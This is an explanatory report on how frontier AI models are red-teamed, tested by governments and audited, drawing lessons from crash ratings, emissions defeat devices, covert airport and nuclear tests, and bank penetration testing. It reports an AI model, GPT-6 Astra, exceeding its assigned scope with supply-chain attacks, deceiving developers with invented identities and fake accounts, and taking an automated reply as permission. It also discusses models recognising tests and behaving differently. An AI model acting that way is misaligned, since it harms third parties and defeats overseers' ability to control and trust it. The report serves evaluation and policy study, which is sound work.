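The developer then fixes the faults, and the team retries the original attacks along with variations on them. Finally, someone has to decide whom to tell about the attacks that worked. Publishing a working attack helps other attackers, but keeping it secret leaves other developers exposed if their models share the fault. Software companies have long-standing practices for disclosing vulnerabilities, and AISI has explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how well those practices suit AI safeguards.

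Red-teamers devise their tasks as they go, so they can catch harms that no benchmark designer thought to test for. But two models' lists of faults are comparable only if equally skilled teams spent equal effort on them. Red-teamers also give no assurance about anything beyond the faults they report, whereas an auditor's opinion covers the parts where nothing seemed wrong as well.

In practice, "red-teaming" covers two activities, and AISI's red team does both. Testers attack a model's safeguards, or they let the model act against a simulated target and observe what it does.

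### Governments as testers

President Biden's 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. It required developers of the largest models to send the government reports that included the results of red-team tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that this duty applied only to systems more advanced than any that then existed. The duty set no standard that a model had to meet, and none was added before the order was revoked. The Trump administration revoked it on its first day in office, according to Mondaq (2026).

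Voluntary testing continued after the change of government. By February 2024 AISI had begun to test models before their release, and late that year it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American body, since renamed CAISI, concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that all five major American developers now take part, but that CAISI still has no permanent legal standing.

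A developer can also decline to submit a model for testing. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that American organisations did get access, and that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic had given no reason when the article appeared.

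Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a *Politico* report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that AISI still tested a pre-release version of the later GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI can test only what developers choose to hand over. Mondaq reports that a committee of the British Parliament wants to put AISI on a statutory footing.

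The current American arrangement rests on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process for advanced hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may also choose those partners with the government to strengthen critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

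All of this is voluntary, and the order bars interpreting its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The classified benchmark selects models for attention, much as the compute threshold does in the EU. The order does not specify how testers should use their 30 days or what they would have to find for the government to object to a release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

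Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain hacking tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The suspension lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Secretary withdrew the restrictions on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

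The sharpest criticism came from Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member who shared the government's view that the risks were serious. The essay described the June order as a licensing scheme in all but name and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. It predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until someone wrote a standard, and that each week of delay would shorten the few months in which a developer can recover the cost of training a model.

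The prediction was too strong, since Commerce lifted the restrictions within weeks. The complaint about standards has held up better. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House finalised its testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date. It had still not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

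Officials have reason to keep their attacks secret, since criminals could use published attacks and developers could train their models to resist only those. There is also a case for keeping rules vague, at least at first. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators should begin with broad principles and close oversight, because safety practices are immature and detailed rules soon become a box-ticking exercise. But neither argument justifies having no public criterion. A government could announce how many hours a model must withstand attacks by a skilled team, and how severe a failure would count, while keeping the attacks secret. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a clear and fair statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

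The criterion can't simply be that no bypass exists. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. A rule that any bypass is enough to suspend a model would have suspended all of them. But some systems took more effort to bypass than others. AISI's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is progress, although several hours is still less than a working day for one expert.

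### What a finding proves, and what silence proves

If a red-teamer gets Model M, with its safeguards in place, to lead a novice through an attack on a copy of a hospital network, the developer's claim is false. The main strength of red-teaming is that the regulator can repeat this demonstration and interpret it without statistics. The demonstration also gives the developer a specific flaw to fix.

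If the team finds nothing, Model M may be sound, or the team may have run out of time or looked in the wrong places. Experts can badly misjudge which is true, as AISI found in late 2026. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released that year would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt and on all eleven that followed. AISI presents such results as the minimum a model can do and believes the true limits are probably higher.

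The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A regulator therefore could not conclude from these failures that a criminal working with Sol would fail too.

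Findings also depend on the testers' set-up. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Break-ins there do not show that the same models could break into a well-guarded company.

### When the model goes beyond its instructions

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise to test whether it would stay within its assignment. In 29.2% of runs, it attacked targets outside the scope of the exercise by completing a *supply-chain attack*, which corrupts software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security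 reviews. It sometimes completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This detail makes it harder to explain the attacks as a simple misunderstanding, and testers who saw only the model's actions would have missed it.

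AISI obtained the 29.2% figure with the classifiers, programs that screen for hacking activity, switched off. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so the figure is not the chance that a customer's copy will do the same. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. AISI still thinks it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks elsewhere.

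OpenAI's system card for Astra, the document that accompanies the model's release, gives a more favourable view. It describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation based on the company's own use of its coding agent. Both results can be correct, because a model may stray less often in everyday programming and more often when a hacking exercise gives it a reason to. A regulator can therefore learn little from a general statement about a model's good behaviour without a description of the situations behind it.

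### Do the testers resemble the attackers?

Red-teamers have some advantages over real attackers. They may have access to the model without its filters, and they can ask the developer how it works. But there are few of them, and they work under contract and stop when the funding ends. Once Model M is on sale, thousands of people can try to misuse it and share whatever works.

*What Should Be Done* also concludes from this that developers can learn to make good safeguards only from large-scale use by real people. The argument supports a public release with tight safeguards that the developer loosens as it learns. It is less persuasive for a harm like the hospital attack, because the developer might have to learn from a hospital losing its computers.

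Time matters at least as much as numbers. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers allow them more computation. It later reported that raising the limit on computation changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A team with a small computing budget will therefore tend to rate a model as safer. The 30 days in the June order may be ample for a safeguard that testers can break within hours, but only if the government has staff ready to do the testing. *What Should Be Done* cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order during much of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos models.

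### Do the repairs generalise?

A developer can repair a fault narrowly, by teaching the model to refuse one wording, or broadly, by removing whatever made that wording work. Retesting with the original attack doesn't show which kind of repair the developer made. OpenAI tested Astra against bypasses from earlier rounds and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds are better evidence of whether a repair was broad, although OpenAI both trained the model and built the attackers.

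The 40-fold increase in the time AISI's experts needed suggests that safeguards can improve in general, not only against old attacks. But AISI measured effort with the methods its experts had at the time. Two months after publishing the figure, it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes an expert a day to break may take a program much less time, so a model's measured resistance can fall without any change to the model.

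Repairs to a model's behaviour are even harder to judge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had been the most aggressive model in the test that reached real people, and newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the training had improved or the newer models recognised the test. If they recognised it, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI also acknowledges that knowledge of past incidents helps testers find similar faults, but that spotting new types of failure remains an open technical problem.

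### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Suppose a team tries to get Model M's help with 40 harmful goals, making 25 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, spread over 12 goals. For 4 of those goals, the answer would really help a novice. The team can truthfully report a success rate of 3% of attempts, 30% of goals, or 10% of goals if it counts only those where the answer would really help a novice.

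Published figures also differ in whether the safeguards were on, how much computation the testers used, who graded the answers, and which version of the model was tested. Comparing figures can mislead even when the models are the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks against real software, and its results seem inconsistent with AISI's.

| Test | What counted as a success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
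|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, supply-chain simulation | Completing an attack outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Irregular, easy tasks | Achieving an assigned hacking objective | 14% | 63% |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Taking control of the target systems | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

A higher figure means a less obedient model in the top row and a more skilled model in the other rows, so averaging the three figures would be meaningless. The regulator of Model M needs to know how often a member of the public could talk the released version into helping with an attack, and none of the figures measures this. The regulator should therefore specify the goals, the number of attempts, the grading and the state of the safeguards before asking for a percentage.

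### Making a failed search worth more

Defenders of red-teaming have good replies to the objection that finding no failures proves little. A regulator can fix the effort in advance and make it part of the criterion. "Four specialists found no universal jailbreak in 400 hours" is a modest claim, but a developer can plan for it and a second team can check it. Automation keeps making attacks cheaper (GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy cost only $168), so the regulator would have to revise the number of hours regularly or state the budget in money.

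Bounties attract people no agency would have thought to hire. A developer might offer $50,000 to anyone who gets past Model M's safeguards in a specified way. If nobody claims the money for six months, any such flaw is probably rare or hard to find. This inference is weaker if a criminal could earn far more by keeping the method secret and using it, for example to extort a ransom from a hospital.

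The regulator can also hire two teams that work separately and compare their lists. Suppose Team A finds 12 faults in Model M and Team B finds 10, and 4 of the faults appear on both lists. Together they have found 18. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the same sort of information, by a method they call *capture-recapture*. Team B found 4 of Team A's 12 faults, or one third. If it also found one third of all the faults there are, its 10 faults imply a total of 30:

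N ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

On this estimate, 12 faults remain that neither team found. The estimate is unstable, since 3 shared faults would have given a total of 40 and 5 would have given 24.

The estimate is also probably too low. The formula assumes that a fault one team found is no easier for the other team to find than any other fault. But both teams are likely to try the well-known tricks early and find the same easy faults, and this overlap makes it look as though they have found most of the faults.

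Suppose Model M has 10 easy faults and 100 hard ones. Team A finds 7 of the easy faults and 5 of the hard ones, while Team B finds 5 of each. On average, they would share between 3 and 4 easy faults and hardly ever a hard one. Their lists would therefore look like the ones above, with 12 faults, 10 faults and about 4 in common, and the formula would again give a total of around 30. The true total is 110, and about 92 faults remain undiscovered. The calculation would also leave out any faults outside both teams' threat models. The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because their findings then have little chance to overlap.

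Repeated retests can distinguish the two cases. After the developer repairs the 18 known faults, new teams of similar strength search one after another, and the developer repairs what each team finds before the next one starts. If 12 faults remain and each team finds a third of what is left, the teams will find about 4, then 3, then 2, then 1. If 92 remain, nearly all of them hard to find, each team will go on finding 4 or 5. A single retest would hardly distinguish these cases, because the first team finds about the same number in both. A regulator should therefore wait until new teams stop finding faults, which takes months that a developer will not want to spend.

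An attacker who finds one wording that works against Model M will use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. The model's developer might object that the model withstood 10,000 of the teams' attempts in a row after the last repair, which puts its failure rate below 0.03% by the rule of three. But that rule assumes random requests, not requests chosen because they work.

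## What fixed tests and staged attacks achieved in cars, airports and banks

For decades, engineers have crashed cars into barriers and measured their exhaust in laboratories. Governments also send mock attackers into airports, nuclear plants and banks. Researchers can check the car tests' predictions against records of what later happened on the road, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models.

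### Crash ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, rates new cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The ratings have no legal force, but carmakers design for them because buyers look them up.

In the original side test, a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. Engineers then rate the car on the dummies' readings, head protection, and how far the structure was pushed in. IIHS compared these ratings with federal records of side crashes from 2000 to 2009, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. According to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), the driver of a good-rated car was 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than the driver of a poor-rated one. Every car in the study had side airbags, so airbags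 alone cannot explain the difference.

The evidence for a newer frontal test is weaker. In the small overlap test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its width, as if clipping a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Federal databases don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. IIHS thinks the effect is much larger in small overlap crashes, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

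Road data can also show whether a pass mark is too lenient. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* found that 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the front and back doors was associated with a 30% lower risk of death for the driver. On most measures, at least three-quarters of the cars were already in the "good" range, yet the measurements still predicted the driver's risk of death. IIHS therefore had grounds for a harder test. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs to take the new test earned a good rating, according to *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021).

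IIHS (2026) estimates that its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates in good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had not risen. This method attributes the entire rise to the tests, although carmakers would probably have made some of the improvements anyway, and IIHS has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Even a fraction of that total would be impressive for a voluntary test.

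### The untested side of the car

IIHS at first ran the small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed in 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened.

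The carmakers had not cheated, and IIHS had even encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that got improvements into more cars quickly. An inspector could not reliably have found the problem by looking. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue were visibly different on the two sides, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical and still did much worse on the passenger's side.

As a check, the engineers crashed the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in an older test that uses 40% of the car's width, and both did well. An IIHS engineer said this was because testers in countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car, so a carmaker selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody was running it on the passenger's side. IIHS added a passenger-side version in 2017, and by 2023 virtually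 every car it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

A regulator could run the equivalent of the passenger-side test on Model M by changing a detail of the exercises that shouldn't matter. If the model refuses to help with an attack on a hospital network but helps with the same attack on a school, its developer has probably fitted the safeguards to the test. As with the SUVs, this can happen without bad intent.

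### The European laboratory cycle

Carmakers in Europe need official approval for each type of car, which includes an emissions test. A technician runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car gets the same test, so the results are easy to compare.

The old pattern, the New European Driving Cycle, was a poor imitation of real driving. Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* describes how it allowed a "cold" start at 85°F, gentle acceleration, an unusually light car, and long stretches at a steady speed. These flaws mattered more once the EU set limits on carbon dioxide in 2009, because the limits applied to the laboratory figures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found that real emissions from new cars exceeded the official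 figure by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015, with the gap more than doubling between 2009 and 2015 (ICCT, 2016). The official figures, which buyers and tax offices relied on, had become less accurate each year.

A newer ICCT report, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the gap at 4% in 2001 and about 37% in 2016. It uses different data, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but both series rise steeply.

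Europe began to replace the cycle in 2017 with one closer to ordinary driving, and this helped. Díaz and colleagues used data from the fuel meters that the EU now requires in new cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, they found a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, the gap was 265% in 2021 and 401% in 2023, mainly because the test assumed that people would drive on the battery much more than they do. With a gap of 401%, a car with an official figure of 40 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre emits about 200.

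A better test can still contain a bad assumption, and firms can sell more of whatever it favours. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while estimated real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and estimated real emissions by 1%.

Regulators could use the meters to correct this without waiting for a perfect test. EU law requires the European Commission to assess whether it could use the readings to adjust each manufacturer's performance figures from 2030. If the Commission made that adjustment, a carmaker would gain little from a low laboratory figure that its customers never achieve.

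### Volkswagen's defeat device

Carmakers could widen the carbon dioxide gap without breaking any rule, but Volkswagen broke American law by selling diesel cars with "defeat devices", parts or software that switch off a car's emission controls. It sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. They met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much as the standard allowed, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

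Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". In the test, a car on rollers follows a published pattern of speeds while nobody turns the wheel, which rarely happens on a road. Using a fixed procedure made results comparable, but it also made the test easy to detect.

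Official follow-up checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that carmakers in the United States had to retest cars after sale, and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Testing more cars on the same rollers would not have exposed the problem, because the fault lay in the test conditions rather than the sample size.

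Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions because they tested cars on the road. The ICCT had commissioned them to test two Volkswagens and a BMW after reports that some European diesels passed laboratory tests but polluted heavily on the road. The BMW met its targets, so clean diesels were possible. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

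Yacobucci lists accusations of the same trick against carmakers going back to 1973, when Volkswagen was one of the accused. Since then, software had come to control the engine, which made the device cheap and hard to see.

The American authorities could at least act on what they learned. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a further $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It also had to submit its repairs for approval. The power to refuse a repair gives a regulator much more influence than being able only to report faults, and in 2017 officials used it to reject Volkswagen's proposal for some Passats with manual gearboxes.

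### What Europe added after 2015

European officials had already been warned. A parliamentary text published by Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, records that in October 2014 ICCT found on-road emissions about seven times the newest limit, and that the Commission did not question how member states enforced the rules. Transport & Environment (2016) blames competition between national approval authorities, because a carmaker could go to another authority if one became too strict. This is a campaign group's view, but the German and Dutch authorities did admit that they made no checks on the road.

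Afterwards the EU added a test on real roads, with portable instruments on the car, so software that recognised the laboratory rollers was no longer enough to pass. According to the European Court of Auditors, member states must also now test cars already in circulation, and the Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties.

The road test seems to have worked. TU Dresden (2025) reports on measurements of passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and concludes that the change finally brought nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels into line with the requirements. These are averages, so individual models may still exceed the limit. The EU's auditors have also warned that carmakers may find ways round the new tests and that high costs may limit independent testing (*EU vehicle emissions laws improved since Dieselgate, but challenges remain*).

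### Covert tests at airports

To test whether airport screeners can spot hidden weapons, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sends testers through checkpoints posing as ordinary passengers. They carry mock weapons and explosives in their bags or on their bodies. A fixed test would work poorly because screeners would soon learn what the test weapon looked like.

In 2015 the results of one round leaked to the press. The testers had succeeded in nearly all of their attempts. The head of the department reassigned the acting chief of the screening agency and ordered new training for screeners, changes to procedures and a review of the equipment. But two years later, the inspector general's testers again found weaknesses in the screeners' work, the equipment and the procedures.

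The finding was credible because the tests were a surprise. Screeners could not raise their performance for the day, so their failures were evidence of how they performed on ordinary days too. Fixing the problem was harder. An inspector general can recommend changes but can't impose them, and the agency has to keep long queues moving while it looks for something that almost no passenger carries. The agency also has hardly any field data, since attacks on aircraft are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of how good the screening is.

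### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must stage a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Attackers carrying weapons fitted with lasers try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop them. The commission sets the attackers' numbers, weapons and other characteristics in advance and keeps the details secret.

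The exercise can't be a surprise, because an unannounced assault on a site with armed guards could get somebody killed, and a second shift has to guard the plant while the exercise runs. The plant therefore knows the date weeks ahead. In 2003 Congress's audit office criticised an earlier version of the programme because some plants defended themselves with more guards than they had on a normal day. If a plant usually has 10 guards on a shift and brings 15 to the exercise, a successful defence doesn't show that 10 would be enough.

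The choice of attackers also created a conflict of interest. The industry's trade association hired a security company to supply a trained attack team for the whole country, and the same company guarded many of the plants. The commission's staff oversee the exercises, which reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

Attackers often exposed serious weaknesses in the older exercises, but in more recent ones the guards have usually won. Defences have improved, since the commission raised its requirements after the attacks of September 2001, but plants have also had years to prepare for a known type of exercise. It is unclear from the results how much each contributed. The programme's main strength is that a plant that fails has to put extra protection in place before the inspectors leave, and the commission can order further changes.

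### Attacks on live banking systems

Banks have the closest precedent for red-teaming an AI system. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework stage attacks on a bank's live systems. One firm studies which criminals or states are likely to attack that bank and how they operate. A second firm then spends weeks or months imitating them. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real break-in.

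Neither scheme was a general legal requirement at first. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests for the financial firms that supervisors select, normally at least every three years. The bank picks and pays the testers, but the law sets requirements for their skill and independence, and the supervisor must approve the test's scope. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may sometimes use their own staff, with the supervisor's permission, but must use outside testers for every third test.

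The test has no pass mark. The bank sends the supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them, and the supervisor confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. Without a pass mark, the bank has less reason to choose testers who are unlikely to break in than it would if it could lose its licence over a single break-in.

It isn't clear how many real break-ins these tests have prevented. Banks keep the findings secret, for good reason, and supervisors publish only general lessons. Brundage and colleagues list CBEST and TIBER-EU among the standards that record good practice in penetration testing, the security industry's term for such attacks. They also warn that simulating a stronger attacker is harder and more expensive. A foreign intelligence service may still break into a bank that kept out a hired team for three months.

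### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Crash tests work partly because the harm is stable. Trees are as hard as they were in 2012, and they don't adapt to changes in car design. IIHS could therefore run one test for a decade and learn from thousands of crashes whether its results predicted deaths. Some AI harms have stable parts, since locked patient records do much the same damage every year, but the way those harms come about changes as attackers, hospitals and models change. The small overlap study used crashes from 2012 to 2020 and appeared in 2023. By the time anyone had collected comparable data on Model M, its developer would have replaced it several times.

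Field data exist for some kinds of harm. A developer that sells access over the internet can see what its model does for customers, and could report how often an agent goes beyond its assignment, much as carmakers report readings from fuel meters. Such reports might have helped reconcile AISI's and OpenAI's different findings about GPT-6 Astra. But carmakers have to show that their fuel meters are accurate, and nobody can yet measure misbehaviour as reliably. Reading customers' conversations also raises privacy questions. For the hospital attack, there may be no useful data, because such attacks should be rare, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used, and a model whose weights are public sends no logs to anyone.

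Once a model is on sale, testers can easily test it without the developer's knowledge by opening ordinary accounts and behaving like customers. Before release, they can't surprise the developer because they need it to give them the model. Hiding a test from the model is a separate problem, because an airport screener has to judge a tester by appearance, while a model processes every word of the task and may detect the test from details that the testers never noticed.

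The Volkswagen case is only partly comparable. Programmers wrote the defeat device, so investigators had software to find and a company to prosecute. A model's evaluation awareness may instead arise in training, without anyone writing code for it. The threat of prosecution would then deter nobody, and investigators who searched the developer's software might find nothing.

Road testing, the remedy that worked on diesels, may carry over to AI better than the threat of punishment. The West Virginia researchers measured the car's emissions in ordinary use and compared them with the laboratory figure, without needing to know how the software worked. A regulator could compare Model M's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of real tasks, with customers' names removed. A large difference, whatever its cause, would be a reason to distrust the test results. A small difference would be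 reassuring only about common behaviour, because a sample of everyday work may include no task in which the model could attack a hospital.

Governments can create the power to compel repairs by law. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of AI still depended on the goodwill of the companies they assessed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American inspection systems, from aircraft to medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the harm to outsiders could be severe, the risks were uncertain, and the information was sensitive or expensive to check. The paper did not measure whether systems with more public involvement worked better. It recommends that governments take a direct part in the AI tests most critical to safety, which would avoid the nuclear industry's problem of mock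 attackers with an interest in the result.

Even a regulator with full legal powers might find it harder to get an AI system repaired than a car. Officials could refuse Volkswagen's proposed fix because they had a way to measure whether a modified Passat was clean. They have no equally good way to check whether a repair to Model M is broad or narrow. If the developer has published the weights, people can also keep using the old version, and nobody can recall their copies.

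## Regulation by independent audit

Outside evaluators of AI have mostly worked at the developer's invitation. Audit-based regulation requires the developer to hire an auditor and give it access. The regulator then relies on the auditor's signed opinion instead of writing its own hacking exercises or employing its own red team.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it allows outside scrutiny of confidential information. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details that matter for safety should stay secret and take an expert to interpret. The developer of Model M would help attackers if it published exactly how its filters work, but if it published only what is harmless, everyone would have to take its word for the rest. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion about it, as accountants do with a company's books.

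### The parts of an audit

Before an audit of Model M begins, someone has to settle six things:

- The *subject* is what the auditor examines, such as Model M, its safeguards or the whole company.
- The *criteria* are what the auditor compares it with. They could come from a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own safety plan.
- The *evidence* is what the auditor gets to see, such as test logs, minutes of meetings, the staff and the model itself.
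- *Independence* means that the auditor has no stake in the answer and that the developer can't dictate it.
- The *opinion* is the signed conclusion, with some indication of how confident the auditor is.
- The *consequence* is what happens if the opinion is bad. It could be a fine, a delayed release, or nothing.

A law may specify some of these and leave the rest open, in which case the company will usually settle them to suit itself.

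### Following the plan and having a good plan

A *compliance audit* checks whether the company did what its plan or the law required, while a *substantive audit* assesses whether that was good enough. The two can produce very different conclusions from the same records.

Suppose the developer's safety plan sets three conditions for selling Model M. The model must solve fewer than 60 of 100 hacking exercises, with one attempt at each. Outside red-teamers must spend at least 200 hours looking for faults. The developer must repair every fault they report and check that the original attacks no longer work.

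The file shows that Model M solved 56 exercises. Two teams searched for 230 hours and reported 18 faults. The developer repaired them all, and the original attacks now fail. The file also contains an engineer's note that Model M solved 78 exercises when she allowed it ten attempts at each. Nobody has tried rewording the 18 attacks or tested the model with novices.

A compliance auditor could sign this opinion:

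> We examined whether the developer followed its safety plan when it released Model M. In our opinion it did, in all material respects. We did not assess whether the plan is adequate, and we give no opinion on whether Model M is safe.

A substantive auditor could sign this one:

> We examined the claim that Model M, with its safeguards, does not enable a low-skilled attacker to disable a hospital network. In our opinion the evidence does not support the claim, though we do not conclude that the claim is false. Model M solved 78 of 100 exercises given ten attempts at each, so the claim depends on the safeguards. Nobody has tested whether the repairs withstand reworded attacks.

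Neither auditor has made a mistake or hidden anything. But the developer could mislead people by announcing that Model M has passed an independent safety audit, because most would assume it meant the second kind of audit.

Compliance audits are still worth having. Two competent compliance auditors should agree about Model M, even though substantive auditors might disagree about how many attempts a real attacker would make. Compliance audits also make a published plan worth reading, because the company can't promise 200 hours of red-teaming and quietly do 20. Critics can then challenge the one-attempt rule knowing that the company follows it. It is sensible for auditors to check compliance and leave others to judge the plan, as long as someone with power over the company is among those judging it.

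Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, judging a company's systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. This still falls short of a full substantive audit, because the best practices in a young industry may not be good enough.

### One model or the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

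The auditor may examine only the company's safest product. The public version of Model M may be well controlled while engineers use an internal version with no filters and wide access to the company's computers. The company may also change the product after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, Model M might refuse to write an attack in one conversation but supply it in harmless-looking pieces to a program that makes many linked requests. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights easy to steal.

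They therefore want the lead auditor to look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The auditor would count hardware because a large amount of unexplained computation could be an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain helps the auditor judge how far to trust it.

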